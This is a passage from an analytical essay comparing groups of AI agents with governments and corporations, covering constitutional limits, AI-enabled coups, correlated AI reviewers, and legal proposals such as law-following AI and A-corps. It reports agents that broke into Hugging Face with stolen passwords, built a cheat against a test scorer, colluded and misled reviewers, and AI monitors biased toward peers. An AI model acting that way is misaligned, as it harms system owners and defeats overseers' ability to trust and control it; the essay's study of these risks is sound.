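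Limits also fail where they exist, often in emergencies. After a fire at the German parliament in February 1933, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended free speech and protection against arbitrary arrest. The constitution allowed such decrees, and this one stayed in force until 1945. Limits can fail even when elections and courts go on as usual. In 1942 the US government began to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them American citizens, from the west coast, and in 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the order that excluded them. This case is close to the second row of Weingast's table, because the government wronged one group while most other Americans stood aside, and some bought the victims' farms cheaply.

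In a coup, the people with weapons stop obeying the rules. Chile had a long tradition of elected government when its armed forces overthrew the president in 1973, and it didn't have another elected president until 1990.

People also had to build these limits, often by accident or after a disaster. In the early 1680s, King Charles II of England used the law against his opponents, the Whigs, while the rival Tories stood by or helped. His successor, James II, then threatened the Tories as well. With both parties now under threat, leaders of each invited William of Orange to invade in 1688, and many of James's officers changed sides. The Bill of Rights the next year listed what a king must not do, so that both parties would recognise a violation. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, uses this case to argue that constitutions often come out of crises. Mittal, Rakove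 and Weingast similarly point to contingent choices that helped the US Constitution to last. Hadfield and Weingast add that two decades of efforts to build the rule of law in poorer countries largely failed. Even if a country copies another's courts and statutes within a few years, it can't copy people's expectation that others will defend them.

The objection therefore applies only to comparisons with constitutional governments. It is a good reason not to compare an AI group with the government of Denmark, but it doesn't affect a comparison with a dictatorship or a military junta, which also has power over people who can't remove it.

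The objection also weakens the reassuring use of the comparison more than the warning, because the reassurance depends on AI groups sharing the restraints on governments. It may even strengthen the warning. If governments overstep their powers despite courts and elections, a group with the same motives and no such restraints would presumably do so more. But removing the restraints on a group that doesn't want power changes very little.

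### Rules among agents

The OpenAI agents of July 2026 had their own rules, including HOLD and VETO, but these governed what agents did to one another. One agent's veto stopped an email that would have misled the owner of a dataset, but neither the owner nor Hugging Face had a veto or could appeal to the agents' rules.

Grinbaum denies that the message board's authority was legitimate. He compares the agents with the parties to Rousseau's social contract, in which separate people become one political body by agreeing to common rules. The agents behaved in some ways as if they had made such an agreement, but Grinbaum says this didn't make them legitimate citizens. Even a real agreement wouldn't have helped much, because a contract among the agents could not bind a company that never signed it. In the ancient story he uses, the angels' oath to one another brings disaster on humans who had no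 say in it.

The board's de facto authority was also weaker than legitimacy in Weber's sense. Someone who asks a stranger for directions treats the answer as a reason to turn left, without believing that the stranger has any right to give orders. Many agents may likewise have followed directions on the board because they looked useful. The agent that wrote "We should obey collective" may have believed that the collective had a right to give orders, but its written reason is weak evidence that it did.

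The board does badly by Raz's standard. The agents had good reason to solve their tasks as instructed and to leave other people's computers alone, and they did worse on both counts by following the board.

Hart imagined a community with rules of conduct but no agreed way to tell which rules are valid, to change them, or to settle disputes about them. He thought it could work only in a small, close-knit group. The board was in roughly this condition, but it had 1,200 members. When agents began to sign their messages, others could check who had written an instruction, but they still had no way to tell whether the writer was entitled to give it.

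Hugging Face ended the attack from outside by locking the agents out, so that their passwords no longer worked. But being stopped by force is different from being accountable. An accountable government leaves office because its own officials accept the result of a vote or the ruling of a court. *The Digital Gorilla* is one of the proposals for creating real limits on AI. It would place AI under checks and balances as a fourth centre of power beside people, states and businesses.

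### Replacing the people who can refuse

AI could also weaken the limits on human rulers. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do all these jobs, a ruler could replace these people with systems loyal only to him. Strikes would no longer stop the economy, and the chain of command would no longer include generals who might refuse an order on grounds of conscience. The ruler could eventually replace even the allies who helped him seize power.

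In Weingast's table, citizens can deter the ruler because he gets 0 points if they resist together, since he can't govern without them. If machines did the work and the policing, he might keep most of what he had. Once he could expect more than 6 points despite united resistance, he would gain by wronging the citizens, and no constitution could deter him by helping them to coordinate.

Forethought's argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as military strategy and cyberattack, along with robots that can do a soldier's physical work. But a ruler wouldn't have to automate a whole army. Forethought notes that a few battalions have been enough for some coups when other forces didn't intervene.

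Designers could build AI soldiers to refuse illegal orders, and such soldiers might refuse more dependably than people, since they would have no family for a ruler to threaten and no pension to lose. Human refusal is a poor safeguard. In 1989, for example, soldiers fired on protesters in Beijing. Forethought accepts that AI systems won't be unquestioningly loyal by default and that people will press for them to obey the law. But it worries that leaders will press harder for AI systems that obey their leaders, particularly when a rival country is arming quickly.

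Machines that run on one model may also all respond to an order in the same way. Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If 20 robot units instead run on copies of one model with the same 10% chance of refusing, they will probably all refuse or all obey, and the chance that all obey is close to 90%. Real commanders aren't independent, since they watch one another, and a ruler can often work around a single refusal. Even so, a ruler who controls the model can privately test different wordings of an order until the model accepts one, while rehearsing a coup with 20 commanders risks a leak. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup.

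Automation could also weaken governments. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, point out that limited government is recent and not guaranteed to last. They argue that very capable AI could push a society out of the "narrow corridor" between a state that is too strong and one that is too weak. A government could use AI to watch and control everyone, or private groups using it could become too strong for any government to restrain. In the second case, officials might still obey the law but lose the ability to enforce it.

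One of Forethought's scenarios raises Hart's question again of what officials treat as law. A government buys robot soldiers in a hurry, and the developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without making clear which comes first. When the head of state gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. A human officer could listen to the courts and parliament and watch what other officers did, as the South Korean commanders could in 2024. The robots would follow whatever orders their training had taught them to treat as valid, and the people who could correct that training might by then be taking orders from the same head of state.

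## What the record of governments and corporations can predict

Governments have often broken the limits on their power, yet humanity is still here. It has also survived corporations, which pursue their goals with far more money and labour than any individual has. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses the record of corporations to question the standard argument that advanced AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something about as bad. The argument has three steps:

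1. Any AI system more capable than the most capable human will probably pursue goals.
2. Those goals will probably be very bad for people, because safe goals are hard to find and hard to instil.
3. Such systems could take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly gathering power and resources.

Grace then replaces "AI system" with "corporation" in the argument. Corporations pursue goals. Maximising revenue is useful for a while, but a company that never stopped could harm everyone, and nobody knows how to give a company exactly the goals that people want. Large companies also have abilities that no individual has, so the third step of the argument implies that they will come to control the future. Most people think corporations cause real problems, but not that they will end humanity.

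Although Grace challenges the argument for existential risk from AI, she considers the risk a reasonable concern. She doesn't see, however, how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely. Corporations may be tolerable because the humans in them can rein them in, or because they aren't clever or coherent enough to take over. If so, the argument about AI has to mention these features and show that AI lacks them.

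### Replies to Grace

The AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein answered that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than humanity. It employs a small share of the world's people, who only partly want the same things and are hard to coordinate. Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep building more capable AI until some of it could overpower humanity.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that humans can't "stack" into superintelligent corporations. If they could, he said, the argument would apply to those corporations, and people should take care to give them good values.

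Other readers doubted that corporations' record is as good as it looks. Corporations are building the most advanced AI, so if AI causes a catastrophe, corporations will have caused it too.

Another reply is that Grace chose the wrong organisations. People worry most about the most powerful AI systems, so the fair comparison is with the most powerful human organisations, which are governments. Companies may lack nuclear weapons only because governments wouldn't let them have any. The British East India Company gained the powers of a government because no government nearby was strong enough to stop it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, describes how the company grew from a trading firm into the ruler of large parts of the Indian subcontinent, with its own army, taxes and laws.

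### Warheads and mass killing

Governments have a much worse record than corporations. In January 2026, nine of them had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). About 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, and between 2,100 and 2,200 were on ballistic missiles on high alert. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Matt Korda, a researcher at SIPRI, warns that in a crisis, leaders of the more authoritarian nuclear-armed states may not receive accurate information or act rationally. The distortion Tullock described, in which messages change as they pass from person to person, would be most dangerous in those states.

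Governments have also killed many millions of people without nuclear weapons. *Isolating the Roles of Religion Ethnicity and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) cites estimates of 60 to 150 million deaths from mass killing in the twentieth century. Even the lowest estimate is nearly twice the 34 million battle deaths it cites for the same period. The political scientist R. J. Rummel, who coined "democide" for murder by government, arrived at a higher total. *20th Century Democide* explains that he raised it from 174 million to 262 million by adding 38 million deaths in the Chinese famine of 1958–1962 and 50 million in colonies. His total therefore depends heavily on which deaths count as murder.

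Armed groups with no right to rule or recognised government can be as deadly as governments. *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) counts 65 active conflicts in 2025, the most since 1946, and more than 255,000 deaths. About 76,500 people died in deliberate attacks on civilians (one-sided violence), the highest number since 1994 according to Gunnarsson (2026), in *UCDP*. Governments committed only about 5,900 of these killings, or 8%, according to an extract from Rustad's paper in Transcend Media Service's *Conflict Trends* (2026). Non-state groups in Sudan committed most of the rest.

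Sources disagree about who is responsible for such killing. *The other superintelligence*, a personal essay, argues that countries are superintelligent agents that no individual can stop, and that Hitler could start a world war only because he had followers. *Final Solutions* (Valentino, 2013) traces most mass killing to a small group of leaders who use it to gain power, keep it or solve some other serious problem, often without active support from the wider society. Both could be right, since a few people can decide to kill and may still need thousands to carry it out.

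In *Final Solutions*, a review of Valentino's book, Stanton objects that this explanation works better for Stalin and Mao than for the Holocaust. The Jews threatened Germany only in Hitler's imagination. The Nazis planned the death camps carefully, but their purpose was irrational and came from hatred. If Stanton is right, some of the worst acts of governments had causes that AI groups may not share, and we can't predict from a group's desire for power alone how much harm it will do.

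The standard argument no longer so obviously proves too much when "government" replaces "AI system". Some governments have taken control of whole nations and killed millions of their people, and a few could now kill far more in a day. However, no government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. Most have never committed mass killing, so being a powerful group agent isn't enough to make an organisation do so.

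### How AI groups differ

Meeting Grace's challenge requires explaining how AI groups differ from governments and corporations, and whether each difference makes AI groups more dangerous. The table compares governments with the AI groups of late 2026.

| Feature | Governments | AI groups now | Effect of the difference on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who object | People who have to live with the results | Agents whose scruples depend on training | Raises it |
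| Speed | No faster than their officials | Can do days of human work in hours | Raises it |
| Copying | New officials need years of education | A company can start thousands of instances at once | Raises it, though copies share mistakes |
| Unity of aim | Officials have careers, parties and rivals | Similar agents often have separate tasks | Unclear |
| Self-improvement | Can change procedures but not brains | Can help companies build better models | Raises it |
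| Rivals | Other governments, some equally strong | Companies and governments that are mostly stronger | Lowers it |
| Lifespan | Decades or centuries | Often hours or days | Lowers it |
| Hardware | Own land, buildings and weapons | Borrow or steal computing power | Lowers it |
| Property and legal standing | Own property and make law | Have neither in their own right | Lowers it, unless they act through people |
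| Judgement | Poor at times, but critics can correct it | Poor at times, with few outside critics | Makes a planned takeover less likely and accidents more likely |

### Employees and paperclips

*Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an essay on Arbital, a website about AI safety, points out that even the tobacco companies that treated the public very badly consist of humans, who would balk at a plan to turn everyone into paperclips. An AI with one badly chosen goal does this in a well-known thought experiment. The economist Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), says superintelligence is already all around us in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. He thinks digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems then lack the feedback that would keep them stable.

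Governments and corporations are made up of people, which protects humanity well against extinction, since hardly any official wants to die. It protects less well against smaller disasters, because people who would never agree to their own deaths may agree to the deaths of strangers. If Valentino is right, leaders don't need enthusiasm from most of the population to carry out mass killings. Soldiers and officials have stopped some rulers by refusing orders, but failed to stop others.

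AI agents have no families or bodies to protect, so whether they object depends on their training and instructions. A few of the July 2026 agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but none warned a human. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 consistently reported the faulty test, while most agents running on some other models copied a teammate's cheat. Some models can therefore object reliably in some situations, but we can't infer much about one model from another's good behavior.

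### Go players and aircraft designers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three ways to be superintelligent: thinking faster, combining many minds, or thinking better. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says corporations come closest to the second, combining many minds, though Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligent" for groups much more capable than any that exist.

Combining minds helps much more with some tasks than with others. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010. The company could hire a strong player, but it would probably not play much better than that player, so it could not beat the world champion. Similarly, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a large group of people who chose their moves together over the internet. But Boeing can design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could, because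 its staff can divide the work into wings, engines and electronics. According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies often make worse strategic decisions than their cleverest employee would.

Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, uses a simple model to show the limits of adding people to a group. Each person suggests an idea whose quality is a random number from a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120. The group keeps the best one. On average, the best of two ideas scores about 111, the best of 100 about 150, the best of 1,000 about 165, and the best of a million about 197. A mind whose ordinary ideas scored 200 would usually do better than the group of a million.

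The model overestimates corporations because it assumes that the group always recognises its best idea. Miles cites a move by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. A commentator thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. If an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested it, the managers would probably have rejected it.

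When Miles made this comparison, he used StarCraft, a strategy computer game, as an example because humans still beat AI at it. In 2019, an AI system reached the level of the game's best players. But better thinking doesn't automatically bring power. Grace notes that elected politicians seem to be only somewhat cleverer than average, and that Mensa, a society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world.

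### A week for the committee

Miles also distinguishes how much work a group can do from how soon it can react. He compares a corporation to a computer disk sent through the post, which carries a huge amount of data but takes days to deliver the first piece. A corporation can put thousands of people on a project, but it can't respond to news faster than its people can read it. He thinks governments can control corporations largely because of this slowness.

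An AI group can be much faster. If it works fifty times as fast as a person, it can do almost a year's work in the week a safety committee takes to reach a decision. The July agents developed their universal cheat in four hours. OpenAI staff had seen an agent using a message board in late May, weeks before the attack. Part of that delay arose because someone had to realise that the board was a problem, not just because people think more slowly.

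Speed helps a group less when it has to wait for the outside world. An agent can write a request for access to a dataset in seconds, but the owner may not read it for days. The delay slows down honest agents and gives others a reason to bypass the owner, as some agents did in July.

### A thousand copies

A government that wants 1,000 more engineers has to recruit them from other employers or wait for universities to train them. A company with a trained model and enough computers can start 1,000 instances in a few minutes. This difference matters for Jenner and Treutlein's reply, because corporations are limited by how many people they can hire and coordinate, while an AI group needs computing power, which companies are adding quickly.

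But copies are less useful than the same number of different people. Miles points out that people's ideas are not really independent, and this is even more true of instances that share the same training. Suppose that three quarters of the variation in his model comes from something all the copies share, such as a gap in what they learned. The best idea from 1,000 copies would then average about 132 instead of 165, which is hardly better than the best idea from ten independent people. Adding more copies might never correct a mistake like the July agents' shared belief in a scorer that did not exist.

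According to Arbital, copies of a paperclip-making AI would cooperate perfectly, unlike a company's staff. An executive may turn down a profitable crime for fear of prison. Even if a company gained by assassinating a rival's chief executive, the employees who took the risk would receive only part of the benefit.

Today's AI agents are somewhere in between. Most of the July attackers ran on one model, yet they sometimes ignored one another's requests to stop. In Cahyono's experiment, agents that had broken a rule together still told an auditor the truth about their partners. Two agents running the same model can have different aims if each has its own task. A developer could change this by giving every instance the same goal and scoring them as a team, so disagreements among today's agents are weak evidence that future agents will disagree.

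### Better brains

Companies and governments improve their procedures, but they can't redesign the brains of their staff. Arbital notes that few companies even use internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. The markets' forecasts are often good, but they may embarrass overconfident managers.

AI can already help improve AI. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that uses its Gemini models, had made one of the calculations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Such gains can add up, because a better model may find the next improvement sooner. But Google's engineers decided what AlphaEvolve should work on and whether to use the result, and the company owned the computers. The July agents exchanged tools and advice that made the group more capable,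 but they did not retrain the model they ran on.

Self-improvement therefore makes the record of governments a poor guide to how quickly the danger might grow. The officials Weber described would have recognised much of the work in a government office a century later, but a group of AI agents that people have learned to control this year may run on a more capable model next year.

### Equally strong rivals

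Corporations operate among other corporations, alliances, governments and the public, all made up of people who think at about the same speed as a corporation's own staff. Arbital adds that outsiders can put pressure on a company's managers personally, for instance by threatening them with prison. Similarly, a government that tries to conquer its neighbours can expect them to resist.

Jenner and Treutlein's critics used this point against them. A soldier with modern weapons could defeat far more medieval farmers than a soldier with a sword could, but no soldier today can take over the world, or even a small city, because other people have modern weapons too. Similarly, humanity may get better at controlling AI as AI improves, and it can use some AI systems to watch others.

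This reply works only if the monitoring AI systems don't join the ones they monitor. Human plotters often fail because they can't trust one another, and it isn't clear that AI systems would have this problem. The peer-preservation experiments are a reason for caution, though they don't show that AI systems would side with one another against people.

People also can't assume they would all oppose an AI group. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* describes how Hernán Cortés defeated the Aztecs with the help of peoples the Aztecs had subjugated, and how Francisco Pizarro used a civil war and the effects of disease against the Incas. The Spaniards were few, but they didn't have to fight everyone at once. An AI group might likewise look for human allies, such as a government that wanted an advantage over its neighbours.

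At present, though, AI groups have much stronger rivals. Hugging Face locked out hundreds of agents without matching their numbers, because it controlled its own systems.

### Short lives and borrowed computers

Governments have territory, buildings and tax revenue, and they usually outlive their leaders. The July agents had none of these. They depended on computers that belonged to OpenAI or to companies they had broken into, and many stopped running within days. Even the message board, which preserved some of their work, was on a system that OpenAI could erase.

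Dependence on people can also give a powerful agent a reason to treat them well. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) criticises earlier economic work for assuming that a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with human goals, would harm people. That work did not analyse the superintelligence's incentives to help or harm them. A ruler who lives on taxes has a reason to keep taxpayers alive, and an AI group that needs people to run power stations has a similar reason. The group's reason would weaken as it needed people less, and would disappear if machines could run the power stations.

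Dependence can also work the other way, making it hard for people to switch something off. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of Sam Altman, whom OpenAI's board dismissed as chief executive in November 2023. More than 90% of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire him and his team. He was back within five days. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but too many people depended on him or had tied their plans to his. A company that relied on an AI group for its payroll, customer service and security might depend on the group too much to shut it down, even if it knew how.

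AI groups also have no property or legal standing. Grace imagines a future in which AI systems can't own anything, vote or earn money, and people treat them with suspicion. In that future, these limits keep AI systems from gaining much power, but they are persuasive, so there is a constant risk that someone will give it to them. The July agents could never have bought the computing power they used, but they got it with stolen passwords.

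Giving AI agents property could therefore make people safer or less safe. *How to Count AIs* considers the worry that its proposed A-corps would help an agent that behaves well only until it is strong enough not to. It replies that such agents would want resources anyway and would get them less visibly without A-corps. If they held their assets through a legal body, courts could monitor and confiscate them. *From Slaves to Synths?* points out that remedies such as licences, liability and sanctions work only if the state can compel obedience. Confiscation makes sense against an AI group that depends on a bank, but not against one that the state is too weak to control.

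Poor judgement is another current weakness of AI agents. A group that spends days trying to deceive an imaginary scorer is unlikely to carry out a careful plan to take over a country. It may still do serious damage by accident, as governments with poor judgement have. The famine that Rummel added to his total followed economic policies meant to make China richer.

On the evidence so far, AI groups have several advantages over governments but lack most of what makes governments hard to remove. Jenner and Treutlein are therefore right that the standard argument should be about AI that keeps improving. The argument should also cover how an AI group would get lasting control of computers and why rivals and owners would fail to stop it. It would then no longer apply to corporations in the way Grace describes, but it would be harder to prove.

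### A record that only survivors can read

No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but when a disaster is rare, 81 years without one is too short a time to show that governments can be trusted with the means to destroy civilisation. If the chance of nuclear war were 1% every year, the chance of avoiding one for 81 years would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. The same yearly risk would make a nuclear war more likely than not over the next 69 years. The record is good evidence against a yearly risk of 10%, which would leave only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of lasting this long, but it doesn't rule out a risk of 1%.

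The historical record is also less useful for predicting disasters that would leave nobody to study them. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets whose governments have had terrible weapons for 81 years. Over that time, the chance of extinction is 1% on 500 of the planets and 50% on the other 500. On average, people survive on 495 of the safer planets and 250 of the more dangerous ones. Historians on all 745 planets can truthfully write that their governments have never destroyed humanity, even though about a third of those planets faced a 50% chance of extinction.

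This is *survivorship bias*, the error of drawing conclusions only from the cases that survived. By this count, survival is still some evidence of safety, because it raises the share of safer planets from a half to two thirds. Some philosophers think it is no evidence at all, because nobody could observe their own extinction. On either view, "it hasn't happened yet" is a weaker argument about extinction than about events such as bridge collapses, which leave many people alive to record them.

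Survivorship bias distorts the record of smaller disasters much less. Many people survived the genocides of the twentieth century and could describe them, and historians can study near misses. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. The records of governments and corporations are therefore most useful for predicting harms that most people would survive, such as wars, massacres and the abuse of captive customers. They are least useful for predicting whether a much more capable agent would leave anyone alive, which is the question Grace's opponents care about most.

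## Applying the limits on governments to groups of AI agents

People who live under a powerful government can divide its power, place legal duties on its officials, give possible rebels something to lose, and expose and punish abuse, so they don't have to rely on its good character. Legal scholars and others have proposed a version of each measure for AI. But these measures restrain governments partly because officials want to keep their jobs and stay out of prison, and AI agents may have no similar desires.

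### A fourth centre of power

When one part of a government oversteps, members of another part often object because they want to protect their own powers, as Madison hoped. Their separate careers make it easier to object. A judge who rules against a minister doesn't work for the minister or need the minister's approval.

*The Digital Gorilla* would extend this arrangement to AI by treating some AI systems as a "societal actor" alongside people, states and businesses. A system counts as an actor if others have to adjust to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. A bank's fraud detection system might qualify if it freezes accounts and staff can't easily unfreeze them. This test doesn't depend on whether the system has beliefs or aims, so the proposal avoids the dispute about group agency.

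People can check AI by refusing to use it, states can ban it or require an off switch, and businesses can limit what their models do. The paper also suggests new institutions. A central oversight body could demand documents from companies, and the law could bar AI from some decisions, such as criminal sentencing and asylum claims. Local communities could veto an AI system or approve it for a limited time. For example, a town might let a system allocate public housing for two years. The system's authority would then end unless the council renewed it, so the council would have to consider alternatives while it still had staff who remembered how to do the work.

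One example in the paper is from 2020, when school exams in the UK were cancelled because of COVID-19 and the government used an algorithm to assign grades. The algorithm systematically marked down students from disadvantaged schools. After a public outcry, the government dropped it and used teachers' assessments instead. Although the students couldn't vote against the algorithm, they could put pressure on the ministers responsible for it.

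That kind of check works when somebody has given an AI system a role and can take it away. Nobody had given the OpenAI agents of July 2026 a role at Hugging Face, so a local veto or an expiry date would not have stopped them. *The Digital Gorilla* also counts businesses and AI as separate centres of power, but a business that profits from an AI system is a poor check on it. The paper warns of "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall.

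### Reviewers that share a model

AI groups can produce more text than people can read, so people will often need AI systems to check other AI systems. METR did this when it investigated the July attack, and its AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they studied. Grinbaum says they were sometimes "too sympathetic to their peers" and suggests this may have biased their judgments of misconduct. This could happen without loyalty, since a biographer who spends years reading someone's letters may also start to see events from that person's side.

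Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI reviewer misses 20% of harmful actions. If three reviewers made their mistakes independently, all three would miss only 0.8% (0.2³). But suppose the three are copies with a shared blind spot that covers 10% of harmful actions. Each copy misses all of those and, independently, one in nine of the rest, for the same 20% total. All three then miss about 10.1%, and adding more copies can't bring that below 10%.

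An AI reviewer from another company may have different blind spots. But *The Digital Gorilla* cites research suggesting that models from different developers may converge on similar internal representations. It leaves open whether those models would also use power in similar ways.

Even a reviewer with different blind spots is a poor check if it gains from approving bad work. In Cahyono's experiment, collusion usually returned after he replaced one partner with an agent that ran on a different model, as long as the agents still benefited from colluding. Companies have the same problem with human auditors who hope to sell them other services.

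AI reviewers can still be useful, but a rejection alone doesn't stop an agent. Some of Vaid's agents copied cheats that an AI reviewer had rejected. A court can restrain a minister because other officials act on its rulings, and an AI reviewer similarly needs someone with the power to stop the agents it reviews.

### A duty to refuse

A clerk who commits a crime on a superior's orders can usually go to prison for it, so an official who wants something illegal done must find someone willing to take that risk. An official with an AI agent may not need anyone else. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that modern law always directs its commands at human beings, even when it regulates companies and states. It uses the term "AI henchmen" for agents that aren't committed to obeying the law and may break it for the people they serve. It argues that a government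 staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to tyranny.

O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require developers to build agents that refuse illegal orders, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. They argue that current models can already reason about laws in ordinary language with some reliability, whereas earlier scholars often imagined that programmers would have to translate a few laws into code, such as traffic rules for a self-driving car. O'Keefe and colleagues expect future agents to look up changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They also support making developers and users liable for what agents do, but think this is a weak safeguard in government, where immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits.

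*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains that the proposal builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. That law assumes that agents still have their own duty to obey the law. Otherwise, an employer could hire someone to harm people and profit from it.

A legal duty might have helped the July agent that took another agent's GO as permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Laws against unauthorised access require permission from Hugging Face itself. An agent trained to ask whose consent the law requires would have had a clear reason to ignore the GO.

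The duty is harder to apply when a group divides up the work. Suppose one agent lists a company's staff, a second writes a message asking people to reset their passwords, and a third sends it to everyone on the list. Together they may have committed fraud, but each might see nothing illegal in its own part. Prosecutors can bring conspiracy charges against people who plan a crime together, but those charges depend on what the people agreed and intended. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that concepts such as intent do not apply easily to AI systems. It adds that lawmakers did not design existing laws for billions of AI agents making small decisions, and that such agents might, for example, learn to get round the rules against manipulating financial markets. Even if every agent in a group tries to follow the law, someone would therefore still need to examine the whole plan.

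An agent that obeys the law will also obey bad laws. In South Africa in 1970, an agent that followed the law perfectly would have helped enforce apartheid. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account only a first step. More than forty scholars met in August 2025 to work on the open questions, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026).

### The twins and the A-corp

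A court can't punish an agent for breaking the law unless it can tell which agent did it. *How to Count AIs* divides this problem in two. "Thin" identity connects each action to a human who is accountable for it. "Thick" identity identifies the AI agent itself, as a unit with stable goals, so that a penalty falls on whatever made the decision.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib illustrate thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. Suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Punishing one twin is still useless, and Anna may even confess to Betty's crimes to keep her free. The law should treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second. Some of the July agents resembled the twins in the second case, since they gave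 up their own chance of passing to help others pass. Threatening to end one agent's run would not deter a group like that.

The A-corp is meant to provide both kinds of identity. Humans own it and AI systems run it. An AI manager holds a secret digital key and can issue limited permissions to other instances, for example letting one read emails and another spend up to $100. Banks and other businesses check these permissions against a public register, and each action leaves a signed record that can be traced to the owners. Unlike the July agents' signatures, these permissions would show whether the sender of an order had the right to give it.

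An A-corp also owns the money and computing power that its AI systems need. If it harms someone, a court can take some of its assets, which gives the managers a reason to prevent harm and to choose their subordinates carefully. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect badly run A-corps to waste their resources and disappear, leaving mostly those that act as coherent agents. But a coherent A-corp won't necessarily obey the law, since it can also keep its assets by breaking the law without getting caught.

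A court also can't take more than an A-corp has. Suppose a risky action would earn an A-corp $50,000 but has a 1% chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million, so the A-corp should not take the risk. But if it has only $2 million to lose, its expected loss is $20,000, and it gains on average by taking the risk. Its owners normally risk only what they have invested. However, courts could hold them personally liable in some cases, such as when they gave the A-corp too little money to cover the harm it might do. Lawmakers could also require insurance.

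Arbel, Goldstein and Salib don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it, some agents will lie about who they are, and some customers would rather not ask. They therefore want to make registration compulsory for AI agents that take significant actions, and to require businesses to check it, much as banks check their customers' identities. These checks would be less effective against agents using stolen passwords, because those agents may appear to be authorised users.

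### Giving AI systems something to lose

Governments also keep the peace by giving powerful people a stake in it. A general with a good pension has more to lose from a failed coup than one who has gone a year without pay.

Salib and Goldstein argue that property and contracts could give AI systems a similar stake. AI systems that could gradually acquire resources by trading would have less reason to seize them. A-corps that profited from trade would also have a reason to act together against any AI system that threatened the legal order.

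Suppose an AI group values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and living peacefully without property at 5. If the group cares only about its average result, it will attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above 5%. If owning property raises the value of peace to 40, the group will wait until its chance is above 40%. Letting the group own property could therefore prevent many attempts by a moderately strong group. It would not deter a group that was likely to win, and a group could use its new wealth to improve its chances.

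An A-corp's human owners can also take its profits and close it down. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge this, but suggest that owners of a successful A-corp might let its AI managers use some of the assets for their own goals, as a kind of salary. The managers have less reason to trust this bargain if the owners can cancel the salary whenever they like, but owners who give up that power also give up some control over the managers. Fearon found the same difficulty in bargains between states.

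Another objection is that AI systems with property could influence the rules meant to restrain them. Businesses already lobby governments and donate to politicians, and *The Digital Gorilla* leaves open what would stop AI systems from gaining similar influence over regulators. A-corps might push for lower taxes, or for weaker limits on air pollution, which harms people more than computers. They might also defend a legal system that protected their contracts with one another but did little for humans, much as Weingast's natural states do little for people without wealth or military power.

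*How to Count AIs* replies that humans would still have the vote. They could tax A-corps and share out the money, exclude them from critical sectors, or let them grow only if they had a good record. Without A-corps, the profits of automation might go to a few AI companies anyway. This is a reasonable answer while voters control the legislature, but A-corps might weaken that control as they grew richer. The legislature would therefore have to limit A-corps' political spending before they became rich.

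Property would have been of little use to the July agents, which were trying to pass a test and often stopped running within days. A way to get credit for showing that a task was impossible might have been more useful. Permission to give up isn't always enough, though, since Vaid's agents had it and many cheated anyway. During training, developers would probably also have to reward honest reports of failure.

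### Ways to reach a human

Civil servants are more likely to report wrongdoing when they believe that management wants to know. Developers could give every AI agent a simple way to contact a human team. This would have helped the few July agents that considered alerting someone but saw no way to do it. Most of the agents never considered it, so they would also have needed training or instructions to contact the team.

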